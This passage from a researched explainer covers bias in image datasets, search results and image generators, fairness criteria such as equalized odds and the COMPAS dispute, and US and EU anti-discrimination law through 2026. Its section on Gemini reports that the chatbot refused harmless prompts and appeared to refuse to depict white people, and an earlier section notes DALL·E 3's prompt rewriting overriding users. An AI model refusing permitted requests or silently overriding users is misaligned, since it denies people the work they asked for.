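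The detailed labels also help explain gaps. Face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", which Xiang and colleagues traced to more varied hairstyles. Software that finds people in pictures did better on darker skin on FHIBE, but better on lighter skin on an older dataset. In one model, the difference disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible, so it probably came largely from poses and obstructions. A developer who responded to either result by collecting more faces of one skin tone would not have addressed the cause.

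More general models produced stereotypes as well as errors. CLIP chose a gender-neutral label with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". This is an example of what Crawford called ex-nomination, in which the dominant group goes unnamed. BLIP-2 sometimes answered neutral questions about people's jobs with "thief" or "drug dealer", and these answers varied with the person's ancestry.

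### Cost and synthetic pictures

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept about a third of them. It also spent about $450,000 on fixed costs, bringing the total to about $74 per published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Even at the purchase price of $10.75 each, it would cost nearly $11 billion to buy a billion pictures, the number each version of CLIP learned from.

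Synthetic pictures would be far cheaper, and an engineer can request equal numbers of male and female surgeons. But image generators also learn from existing pictures, and without correction DALL·E 2 produced few female chief executives. Specifying gender equalises the numbers, but the generator still determines the clothes, backgrounds and poses. If children appear beside female surgeons more often than beside male surgeons, the pictures contain the kind of unlabelled clue that made balancing fail in COCO. Generators also can't supply reliable detail about people who rarely appear in their training data.

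Xiang and colleagues similarly argue that bias tests using synthetic data miss the nuances of real situations. They did use an image generator for the smaller task of painting over bystanders and licence plates, and then had people check every picture. Synthetic data seems much safer for this than as a substitute for photographs of under-represented groups.

### Small groups and disputed categories

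Groups get small quickly when engineers combine attributes. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of 9 pictures. In a group of 9, a single mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points. The smallest groups have one picture, so subsampling every group to that size would leave one picture per group. Reweighting keeps all the pictures, but a single picture then has to represent each of the smallest groups. Engineers therefore have to merge groups or choose a few combinations to balance, and the combinations they leave out may have the largest errors.

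Balancing a dataset across groups also requires defining the groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers judge each person's race from a photograph, and eventually discarded pictures on which no two agreed. That probably removed many people of mixed ancestry. They also dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders for lack of examples, so their race-balanced dataset leaves out several of the groups with the fewest pictures. In *Data, Power, and AI Ethics*, Denton criticises datasets for presenting categories like race and gender as natural and beyond dispute.

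Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin tone rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that skin tone varies with the lighting and can't distinguish East Asian from white people. Neither skin tone nor ancestry is a good replacement for the other. FHIBE records both, and the gaps between groups defined by both were much larger than those between groups defined by only one.

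### Privacy

Collecting more pictures of under-represented people can expose them to other harms. Buolamwini and Gebru note that a group can be rare in face datasets yet often targeted by face recognition. They cite a 2016 investigation which found that US police face recognition networks included at least 117 million people, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans than other people and to search for them in these networks. Better training data would reduce false matches for Black people but also make them easier to track.

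Engineers can sometimes avoid collecting extra data. For the face-matching models, Xiang and colleagues suggest making the software handle different hairstyles better instead of gathering more pictures from particular demographic groups.

Even with consent, the dataset's creators had to choose between privacy and useful labels. They asked people about disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published only totals because the dataset is public. This protects the people pictured, but it also prevents outside researchers from using those labels to check whether a model works worse for disabled people.

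## Setting the mix of people that a system shows

A company can change what a model learns by balancing the training data. It can also directly control who appears when somebody searches for pictures of a "CEO" or asks an image generator to draw one. To do that, it needs a target share of the pictures for each group, and people disagree about what those targets should be.

### Choosing a target

In July 2013, women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). In 2012, 27% of chief executives in the United States were women. The table compares Google's results and two invented sets of 100 pictures against two possible targets, assuming each picture shows one person.

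| Women in 100 pictures | Target: US chief executives (27) | Target: equal shares (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (Google in 2013) | 16 too few | 39 too few |
| 27 | On target | 23 too few |
| 50 | 23 too many | On target |

The set with 27 women accurately reflects the workforce but is far from equality. Google's real results showed fewer women than either target, so Google could have added 16 women without first deciding which target was right.

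A third possible target is the general population. For sex, this is nearly the same as equal shares. For race it isn't, and the target depends on which population is used. One based on the whole world would make most of the chief executives shown Asian. Equal shares can also be far from the workforce. In an example in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), a language model estimated that doctors are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Equal shares for these four groups would make 25% of the doctors shown Black, more than four times the estimate.

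Sometimes the user's request already settles a trait of the person to be shown. A request for "a female CEO" specifies sex, and a request for a medieval king of England largely determines race.

A target applies to a large number of pictures, but a user may see only four. If a generator draws each chief executive independently, with a 27% chance of a woman, all four will be men about 28% of the time (0.73⁴). A company that wants every user to see a range of people has to set the mix within each batch.

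### What image searches show

The CEO figures come from *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, by Kay, Matuszek and Munson. They had three people label each picture and compared the results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Google's results were more accurate than the CEO example suggests, since nearly half of the occupations were within five percentage points of the real figure. On average, a job in which 50% of workers were women would have about 45% women in its pictures. There was also some evidence that the search results exaggerated stereotypes, making male-dominated jobs look even more male.

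How the pictures portrayed women mattered too. Several of the top pictures of female construction workers were of models posing in skimpy costumes and hard hats. These pictures would count as an improvement in an audit that only measured the number of women.

Later audits found much the same gap. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found men over-represented in a majority of the jobs it examined. *An Image of Society* (2021) found that a job with 50% women would have 42% women in its pictures, and a job with 22% people of colour would have 16%. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) matched 685 occupations to official statistics. Its averages work out at about 54% men in the workforce and 57.5% in Google's pictures. Most such audits use searches the researchers picked by hand, as *Perceptions in Pixels* points out,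 so they don't measure what a typical user sees.

Matching the share of women would still leave other distortions. A search engine could show the correct proportion of female chief executives but make them look younger than they typically are. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce.

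### Do the pictures change what people believe?

Image search results do shift people's estimates of how many women work in a job, but for familiar jobs the effect seems small. Kay and colleagues asked people what share of workers in a job were women, waited two weeks, showed them search results with an altered mix of men and women, and asked again. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second answer. At that rate, raising women from 11% to 50% of the results for "CEO" would raise people's average estimate by less than 3 percentage points.

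Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google to look up occupations. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures linked the jobs to one gender more strongly than those who had searched for text, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) found a much larger effect for jobs that people knew nothing about, such as "peruker", a maker of wigs. After seeing pictures that were 90% men, participants chose a woman as the more likely person to do such a job 31% of the time, compared with 58% after seeing equal numbers of men and women. Seeing equal numbers also made them more likely to pick the woman when choosing between two imaginary job candidates.

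So pictures probably matter most when people have little other information, which may often be true of children. None of these three experiments followed people for more than a few days after they saw the pictures, so the effect of years of searching is unknown.

Users may not welcome a correction. Kay and colleagues found that people rated search results higher when they matched the stereotype of a job. An engineer who tunes a search engine to please its users could therefore strengthen the stereotype without intending to.

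### Three ways to change the mix

A search engine can change the mix by re-ranking its results. To build a page of eight pictures with *k* women, Kay and colleagues took the top *k* pictures of women and the top 8 − *k* pictures of men, and kept them in their original order. Re-ranking works well only if there are enough good pictures to promote. In a search for construction workers, it could just move the models in costume up the page.

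Engineers can set the mix of people that an image generator shows by adding demographic terms to the prompt, since there are no existing pictures to re-rank. If group *i* should have a share *qᵢ* of *N* pictures, the system requests about *qᵢN* pictures of that group. In Nizam and Davis's version, the user chooses the kind of target, and a language model looks up the statistics and writes prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian". The system records the target and the sources so anyone can check them.

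The researchers tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, aiming for equal shares of people with light, medium and dark skin. For high-status jobs, the share of pictures showing people with dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%, close to the target of a third.

An older prompt method, EntiGen, overshot in the same test, producing dark skin in 78% of the pictures for high-status jobs and 93% of those for low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis explain that captions on the web rarely mention light skin, so adding "light skin" to a prompt has little effect, while adding "dark skin" has a strong one. This is a practical consequence of what Crawford called ex-nomination. Engineers therefore have to count the people in the finished pictures, because the words in the prompts don't reliably predict who will appear. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether the added words also changed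 people's clothes or surroundings.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, changes the generator itself. It can be effective, but it requires access to the model and a lot of computing power, and it can reduce picture quality or make the model lose other things it had learned. It is also harder to adjust to a different target.

### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced that the company's image generator would now produce people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates the change to 18 July 2022. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" but didn't explain how it worked.

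In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This result is hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't show that the mix matched the world's population. That target is debatable for firefighters, since about half the world is female but most firefighters are men.

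OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in 2023. The people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT was already rewriting vague prompts to add detail, so OpenAI instructed it to describe a more diverse range of people too. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce new biases, or go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

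The rewriting was also imperfect on OpenAI's own test of how well the system followed the intended behaviour. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. When a second model revised the rewritten prompts, the score rose to as high as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the instructions alone, partly because the second step made the system slower.

### Gemini's historical figures

At the start of February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

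The next day the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

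Raghavan blamed the inaccurate pictures on overcompensation. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He added that Google had not meant Gemini to refuse to show any group, and that a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced that picture.

Raghavan didn't say whether "tuning" meant retraining the model, rewriting prompts or both, but the historical error could happen either way. A rule that looks only for racial terms would find none in the word "Viking" and apply the default mix, even though the word implies a time and place that largely determine who should appear. A system needs to recognise implied specifications as well as stated ones, which takes some knowledge of history.

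Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised changes, including better testing before launch.

### Generators in 2026

Image generators still have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with the versions of a Google model and an OpenAI model available that January. Each picture came from one of four prompts that specified only a photorealistic person. Software estimated each person's gender and race.

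| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Women make up 61.5% of the people in the two models' combined pictures, which looks fairly balanced although neither model is. The software classed about 96% of the people from each model as white, and none of the 1,600 from Gemini as Black. The software may have overstated the white share, because many of the people in Gemini's pictures had medium skin tones. Even so, the pictures show a much narrower range of people than Raghavan described in 2024. Balestri suggests that Gemini's skew toward women could be an overcorrection, but the study can't test that.

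The prompts went through the companies' interfaces for developers, so chatbots that rewrite prompts may show a different mix.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. All four under-represented women relative to the US workforce, by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Men are 52% of American scientists but were 82% to 99% of the scientists in the pictures.

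*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models using prompts with places, occupations and surnames, for which public data give the real racial mix. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most and also produced lighter and more uniform skin tones.

These last two audits use real populations as the target. Many others use equal shares, and *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises automated audits for doing so without good justification. Readers can't learn much from a headline that calls a generator "biased" without knowing which target the auditor chose.

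### The political dispute

Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics saw the Gemini pictures as evidence of a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that went wrong. The critics had a strong case about the product. It gave false pictures of history and appeared to refuse to show white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described it as often downplaying or ignoring them elsewhere. But an earlier generator that drew almost every chief executive as a man was also inaccurate, and trying to correct that wasn't unreasonable.

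The dispute reached US government policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy and objectivity first when answering factual questions. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape a model's answers.

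The order applies only to government purchases. It covers models that can write text, so a stand-alone image generator seems to fall outside it, even though pictures are among its main examples. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The order's accuracy requirement is clearly right for a picture of the Founding Fathers, but it is much less helpful for a picture of "a CEO", because the user hasn't asked a factual question and the company still has to decide whom to show.

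A developer who leaves the output uncorrected is still choosing which mix of people to show. OpenAI explains that image generators are trained to match their training data, including its biases. An uncorrected generator therefore shows the mix of people in captioned pictures from the web, after whatever filtering the company did, and that mix needn't match any workforce or population. Balestri's results also make it hard to regard the default as a description of the world, since changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt changed the output from nearly all men to mostly women.

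*Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* argues that a system that mirrored society perfectly would still reflect its injustices, so developers have to decide what would be fair. That doesn't justify every correction. A company that secretly adds words to a user's prompt overrides the user in a way that a skewed default does not, and users have good reason to object.

Disclosure would answer part of that objection. The executive order lets suppliers be open about such judgments by disclosing a model's instructions or other documents, and Nizam and Davis's system records the target for every prompt. Letting users change the target would answer more of it, although Nizam and Davis warn that someone could use that control to exclude a group entirely.

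## Using group membership deliberately in decisions

In computer scientists' narrower sense, awareness means considering a person's group when making a decision about that person. For example, an employer might consider an applicant's group when choosing whom to interview, whereas a company that adjusts who appears in its pictures isn't making a decision about a particular person. Awareness can make decisions both fairer and more accurate, but in US hiring it is also the response most likely to break the law.

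### When the same fact means different things

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, 70% of applicants without a career gap would succeed in the job. A career gap lowers the success rate to 40% in group A but does not change it in group B, perhaps because most gaps in A come from being fired and most in B from raising children. Applicants with a gap make up 10% of group A and 50% of group B.

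| | Applicants | Would succeed | Blind model's score | Aware model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no gap | 900 | 630 | 70% | 70% |
| A, gap | 100 | 40 | 65% | 40% |
| B, no gap | 500 | 350 | 70% | 70% |
| B, gap | 500 | 350 | 65% | 70% |

A blind model can't separate the two kinds of gap. Of the 600 people with gaps, 390 would succeed, so the model gives all 600 a score of 65%. If the employer selects everyone who scores above 68%, it selects 90% of group A and 50% of group B. If the model also uses each person's group, the same cut-off selects 90% of A and all of B.

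The aware model also predicts success more accurately. A prediction is correct if the model selects someone who succeeds or rejects someone who would fail. The blind model is correct for 1,190 of the 2,000 applicants (59.5%), and the aware model for 1,390 (69.5%). The 500 extra people the aware model selects succeed as often as the others it selects.

The size of the benefit depends on the cut-off. At 60%, the blind model would select everybody, and its only disadvantage would be selecting 100 people from A with poor prospects. Awareness doesn't make the selection rates equal either, since B's rate is now higher.

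### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives another example of an error that comes from ignoring groups. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the opposite. A company that looks for talent among economics students will choose the less talented members of the minority, even if it selects the same share of each group.

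Their definition of fairness is that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar treatment:

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and *d*(*x*,*y*) measures how different they are for this task. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the system gives *x* each possible outcome, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. When the only outcomes are an interview or a rejection, the simplest version of *D* is the difference between the two people's chances of an interview. If *d*(*x*,*y*) is 0.1 for two applicants and one has an 80% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%.

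The definition uses probabilities because a sharp cut-off treats nearly identical people in opposite ways. Suppose applicants have test scores, and two people are 0.05 apart for each point of difference between their scores. A cut-off at 70 would reject someone with 69 and accept someone with 70, which violates the definition. A lottery would satisfy it if the chance of an interview rose steadily from zero at 60 points to certainty at 80.

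Within this limit, the organisation can pursue its own aims. Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the rule that best serves those aims. Some rule always qualifies, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies the condition for any *d*, though that rule may be useless.

Awareness here means that *d* takes group membership into account. In the career-gap example, a good measure would put an applicant from B with a gap very close to one without a gap, and an applicant from A with a gap further away. Setting these distances requires knowing the applicants' groups.

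The hard part is agreeing on *d*, and Dwork and colleagues call access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two applicants who each have a year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Somebody has to put a number on the difference between them, then do the same for every other pair.

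The employer with 2,000 applicants has almost two million pairs of applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that even writing down the measure could be infeasible for a very large population, and proposes a weaker guarantee instead. This difficulty is probably why the idea has influenced how researchers think about fairness more than how companies build products.

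Treating similar people similarly also permits large differences between groups. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender that shows a better loan advertisement to people with high credit scores. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in a minority group have low scores, as do 90 of the 900 people outside it. A lender that wanted to avoid the minority could replace the worse advertisement with an insulting one. It would treat everyone with a low score identically, but drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

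For such cases they suggest a form of affirmative action that requires equal results between the groups and applies the similarity rule only within each group. The method matches members of the minority to members of the majority so as to minimize the total distance between matched people, and bases each minority member's treatment on that of their matches. A related option is to adjust the distances, because the original measure may miss potential that people had no chance to develop, so the strongest members of the minority should count as similar to the strongest members of the majority.

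### Three criteria for groups

Most engineers compare rates between groups to avoid having to choose *d*. The table applies three common criteria to the earlier example of a lender that approves everyone with a high score.

| Criterion | What has to be equal | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good payers approved | 80% | 50% |
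| Equalized odds | Share of good payers approved | 80% | 50% |
| | and share of defaulters approved | 20% | 6% |

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds to replace demographic parity, which they considered seriously flawed. A company can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. This can easily happen by accident when it has little data on the second group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a company picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can later point to their failure.

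Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow perfect prediction, and they get easier to satisfy as the model becomes more accurate.

The weakness of these criteria is that they depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. That is reasonable for loans, where a missed payment is a fact, but much less so when the outcome is a manager's rating. A prejudiced manager will record fewer successes in one group, and the criterion will then leave out the people he marked down. If engineers believe the groups are equally suitable and the labels are biased, demographic parity is the better choice.

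### Setting a cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues also gave a simple way to meet these criteria without retraining the model:

1. Take the existing score and a set of past cases with known groups and outcomes.
2. For each group, work out what share of the good payers and what share of the defaulters every possible cut-off would approve.
3. Find the sets of cut-offs, one for each group, that satisfy the chosen criterion.
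4. From those, pick the set that costs the lender least, and apply each person's group cut-off to their score.

Equal opportunity is straightforward to achieve with a separate cut-off for each group. If a cut-off of 620 approves 80% of the good payers in group X, and one of 580 approves 80% of those in group Y, the lender can use 620 for X and 580 for Y.

Equalized odds usually needs a lottery as well, because cut-offs that give good payers the same approval rate in both groups rarely do the same for defaulters. In the lender's example, the score is only high or low. The lender could approve a random 68% or so of the high scorers in X, and all the high scorers plus a random 8% of the low scorers in Y. In both groups, 54% of good payers and 13.5% of defaulters would then get a loan.

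This is a strange kind of fairness, because good payers in Y gain only a little, from 50% to 54%, while good payers in X fall from 80% to 54%. This happens because the score separates good payers from defaulters differently in the two groups, and a lottery can only remove information from the score.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They counted someone as defaulting if that person failed to pay some debt for at least 90 days. They imagined a lender that profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them avoid default, and calculated its profit under each rule.

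| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people when everyone faced the same cut-off. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equal opportunity closed the gap and cost the lender about a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

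Equalized odds cost the lender more because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in these costs. Under an ordinary cut-off, people who would repay miss out on loans if they belong to a group that the score predicts badly. Under equal opportunity, the inaccuracy costs the lender money instead, and the lender is able to improve the score.

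They constructed one case in which a score discriminates by using something like the languages spoken at home, and another in which the score uses only wealth, which does determine repayment. The scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics in both cases, so no test based only on those statistics can tell them apart. They therefore recommend using the criteria to find possible problems, not to certify that a score is fair.

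Group cut-offs use group membership to equalise error rates, whereas the aware model in the career-gap example used it to improve predictions. The lender accepts worse results in exchange for equal error rates.

### COMPAS and the conflict between criteria

An organisation can't simply adopt every criterion at once. The best-known dispute over this is about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity.

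Both were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Suppose a share *p* of *N* defendants will reoffend. The tool misses some of them (the false negative rate, FNR), so it correctly labels *p*(1 − FNR)*N* people high-risk. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high-risk labels that are right. For every correct label there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

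$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's high-risk labels are all correct or all wrong.

Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of high-risk labels are correct and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The real tool's false negative rates also differed between the groups, but a difference in base rates alone can produce a large gap.

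Predictive parity differs slightly from calibration, which compares people with the same score instead of everyone above a cut-off. For a score with only two levels, calibration implies predictive parity, so the formula applies directly to the lender's high-or-low score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. For scores like these, Chouldechova cites a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration conflicts with equalizing the two groups' average scores both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

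The gap in false positive rates matters if courts give longer sentences to people labelled high-risk. Suppose a low-risk label means one year in prison and a high-risk label means three. If the false positive rate is 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, then among defendants who would never have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about four months longer, on average, than white defendants.

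A court could close the gap in false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. A high-risk label would then mean a greater risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. Better prediction is the only change that improves both measures. If 90% of high-risk labels were right instead of 60%, the false positive rates in the example would be about 7.5% and 4.6%.

Any tool with predictive parity would have had unequal error rates on these records, so ProPublica's figures don't show that Northpointe built the tool badly. Northpointe's reply doesn't show that the results were fair, either. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so statistics can't settle which error rates a court should accept. The base rates are also open to dispute, because differences in policing affect who has a recorded offence.

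### US law in late 2026

US discrimination law has two main parts. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991.

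Satisfying one part can make it harder for an engineer to satisfy the other. A blind model avoids disparate treatment but can have a disparate impact through proxies. Group-specific cut-offs can remove that impact, but they treat people differently by group. The 1991 law that added disparate impact also bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so an employer that used Hardt and colleagues' method would probably break it.

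In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also pushed them to drop pending ones, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*.

The government went further on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing has to prove that the practice caused the gap between groups and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller gap.

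The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports a legal challenge to the change. The Education Department also dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

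Disparate impact is still part of the law. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. Workers can still sue under Title VII and some state laws, and New York recently wrote disparate impact into its own law. Former officials quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible. They also criticise the department for relying on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone.

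Employers have also lost some protection for using group membership in decisions. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that employers can no longer defend a new decision by showing they followed the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines in good faith. Supreme Court decisions that allow some narrow voluntary affirmative action plans still stand.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) describes the resulting conflict for employers. An employer whose neutral test produces a racial gap may be sued if it keeps the test. If it changes the test because of the gap, the federal government may regard the change as race-conscious. A blind model is now clearly the safer choice at the federal level, but it still carries legal risk in some jurisdictions.

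### Sensitive data in the European Union

The EU has been moving towards letting engineers use group data, though mainly to test and correct systems. Its data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, when they strictly needed such data to detect and correct bias.

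The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, replaced this with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. The provider may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose. The provider must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

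The new article also covers companies that supply or use other AI systems, subject to safeguards. Mondaq reports that the European data protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply, but warned that this must not weaken data protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Act's obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2027 and 2028.

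Article 4a suits some technical responses better than others. An engineer can delete ethnicity data after using it to measure error rates or reweight training data. Group cut-offs require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data.

### When group data is missing

Many organisations don't know which groups their applicants belong to, and the US government is about to stop collecting some demographic data from employers. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) proposed ending the reports in which employers give it the demographic make-up of their workforces. In December it voted to drop the 60-year-old requirement, which covers tens of thousands of companies, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Companies can still collect the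 data for themselves, but they have less reason to.

The best solution is usually to ask people which groups they belong to, with their consent, and keep the answers away from whoever makes the decisions. An organisation that can't ask everyone can ask a sample, which is enough to compare error rates and choose between models.

Otherwise it can infer people's groups from other information, such as surnames and addresses. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, propose a method for when nobody's group is known:

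1. Choose inputs that probably differ between groups, and fit a statistical model that sorts people into clusters. This gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster.
2. Work out how much of every input those probabilities can predict, and keep only the remainder.
3. Train the main model on the remainders, with a limit or penalty on how closely its predictions follow the estimated groups.

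On several standard datasets, Lin and Booth report much smaller gaps between groups and a modest loss of accuracy. The main risk is that the clusters don't match the intended groups. A program that sorts people by income and address might separate rich from poor instead of Black from white, and without true labels an engineer would struggle to notice.

Even good guesses distort an audit. In the first hiring example, the employer hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and 80% of each group lived in its own district. An auditor who used district to guess people's groups would compare 54% with 36% and report a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 30. When the groups are the same size and a fraction *a* of the guesses is right in each, the measured gap is

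$$\text{measured gap}=(2a-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

so an auditor who knows that *a* is 0.8 can divide 18 by 0.6 and recover the 30.

The correction works only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to hiring. Suppose the employer prefers northerners, and hires 65% of northerners and 40% of southerners in group A, but 50% of northerners and 25% of southerners in group B. The true rates are still 60% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 30 points. The auditor now compares 62% with 28%, a gap of 34 points, which the correction increases to 57. An auditor should therefore check the guesses against a sample of people whose groups are known, and test whether the mistakes are linked to the outcome.

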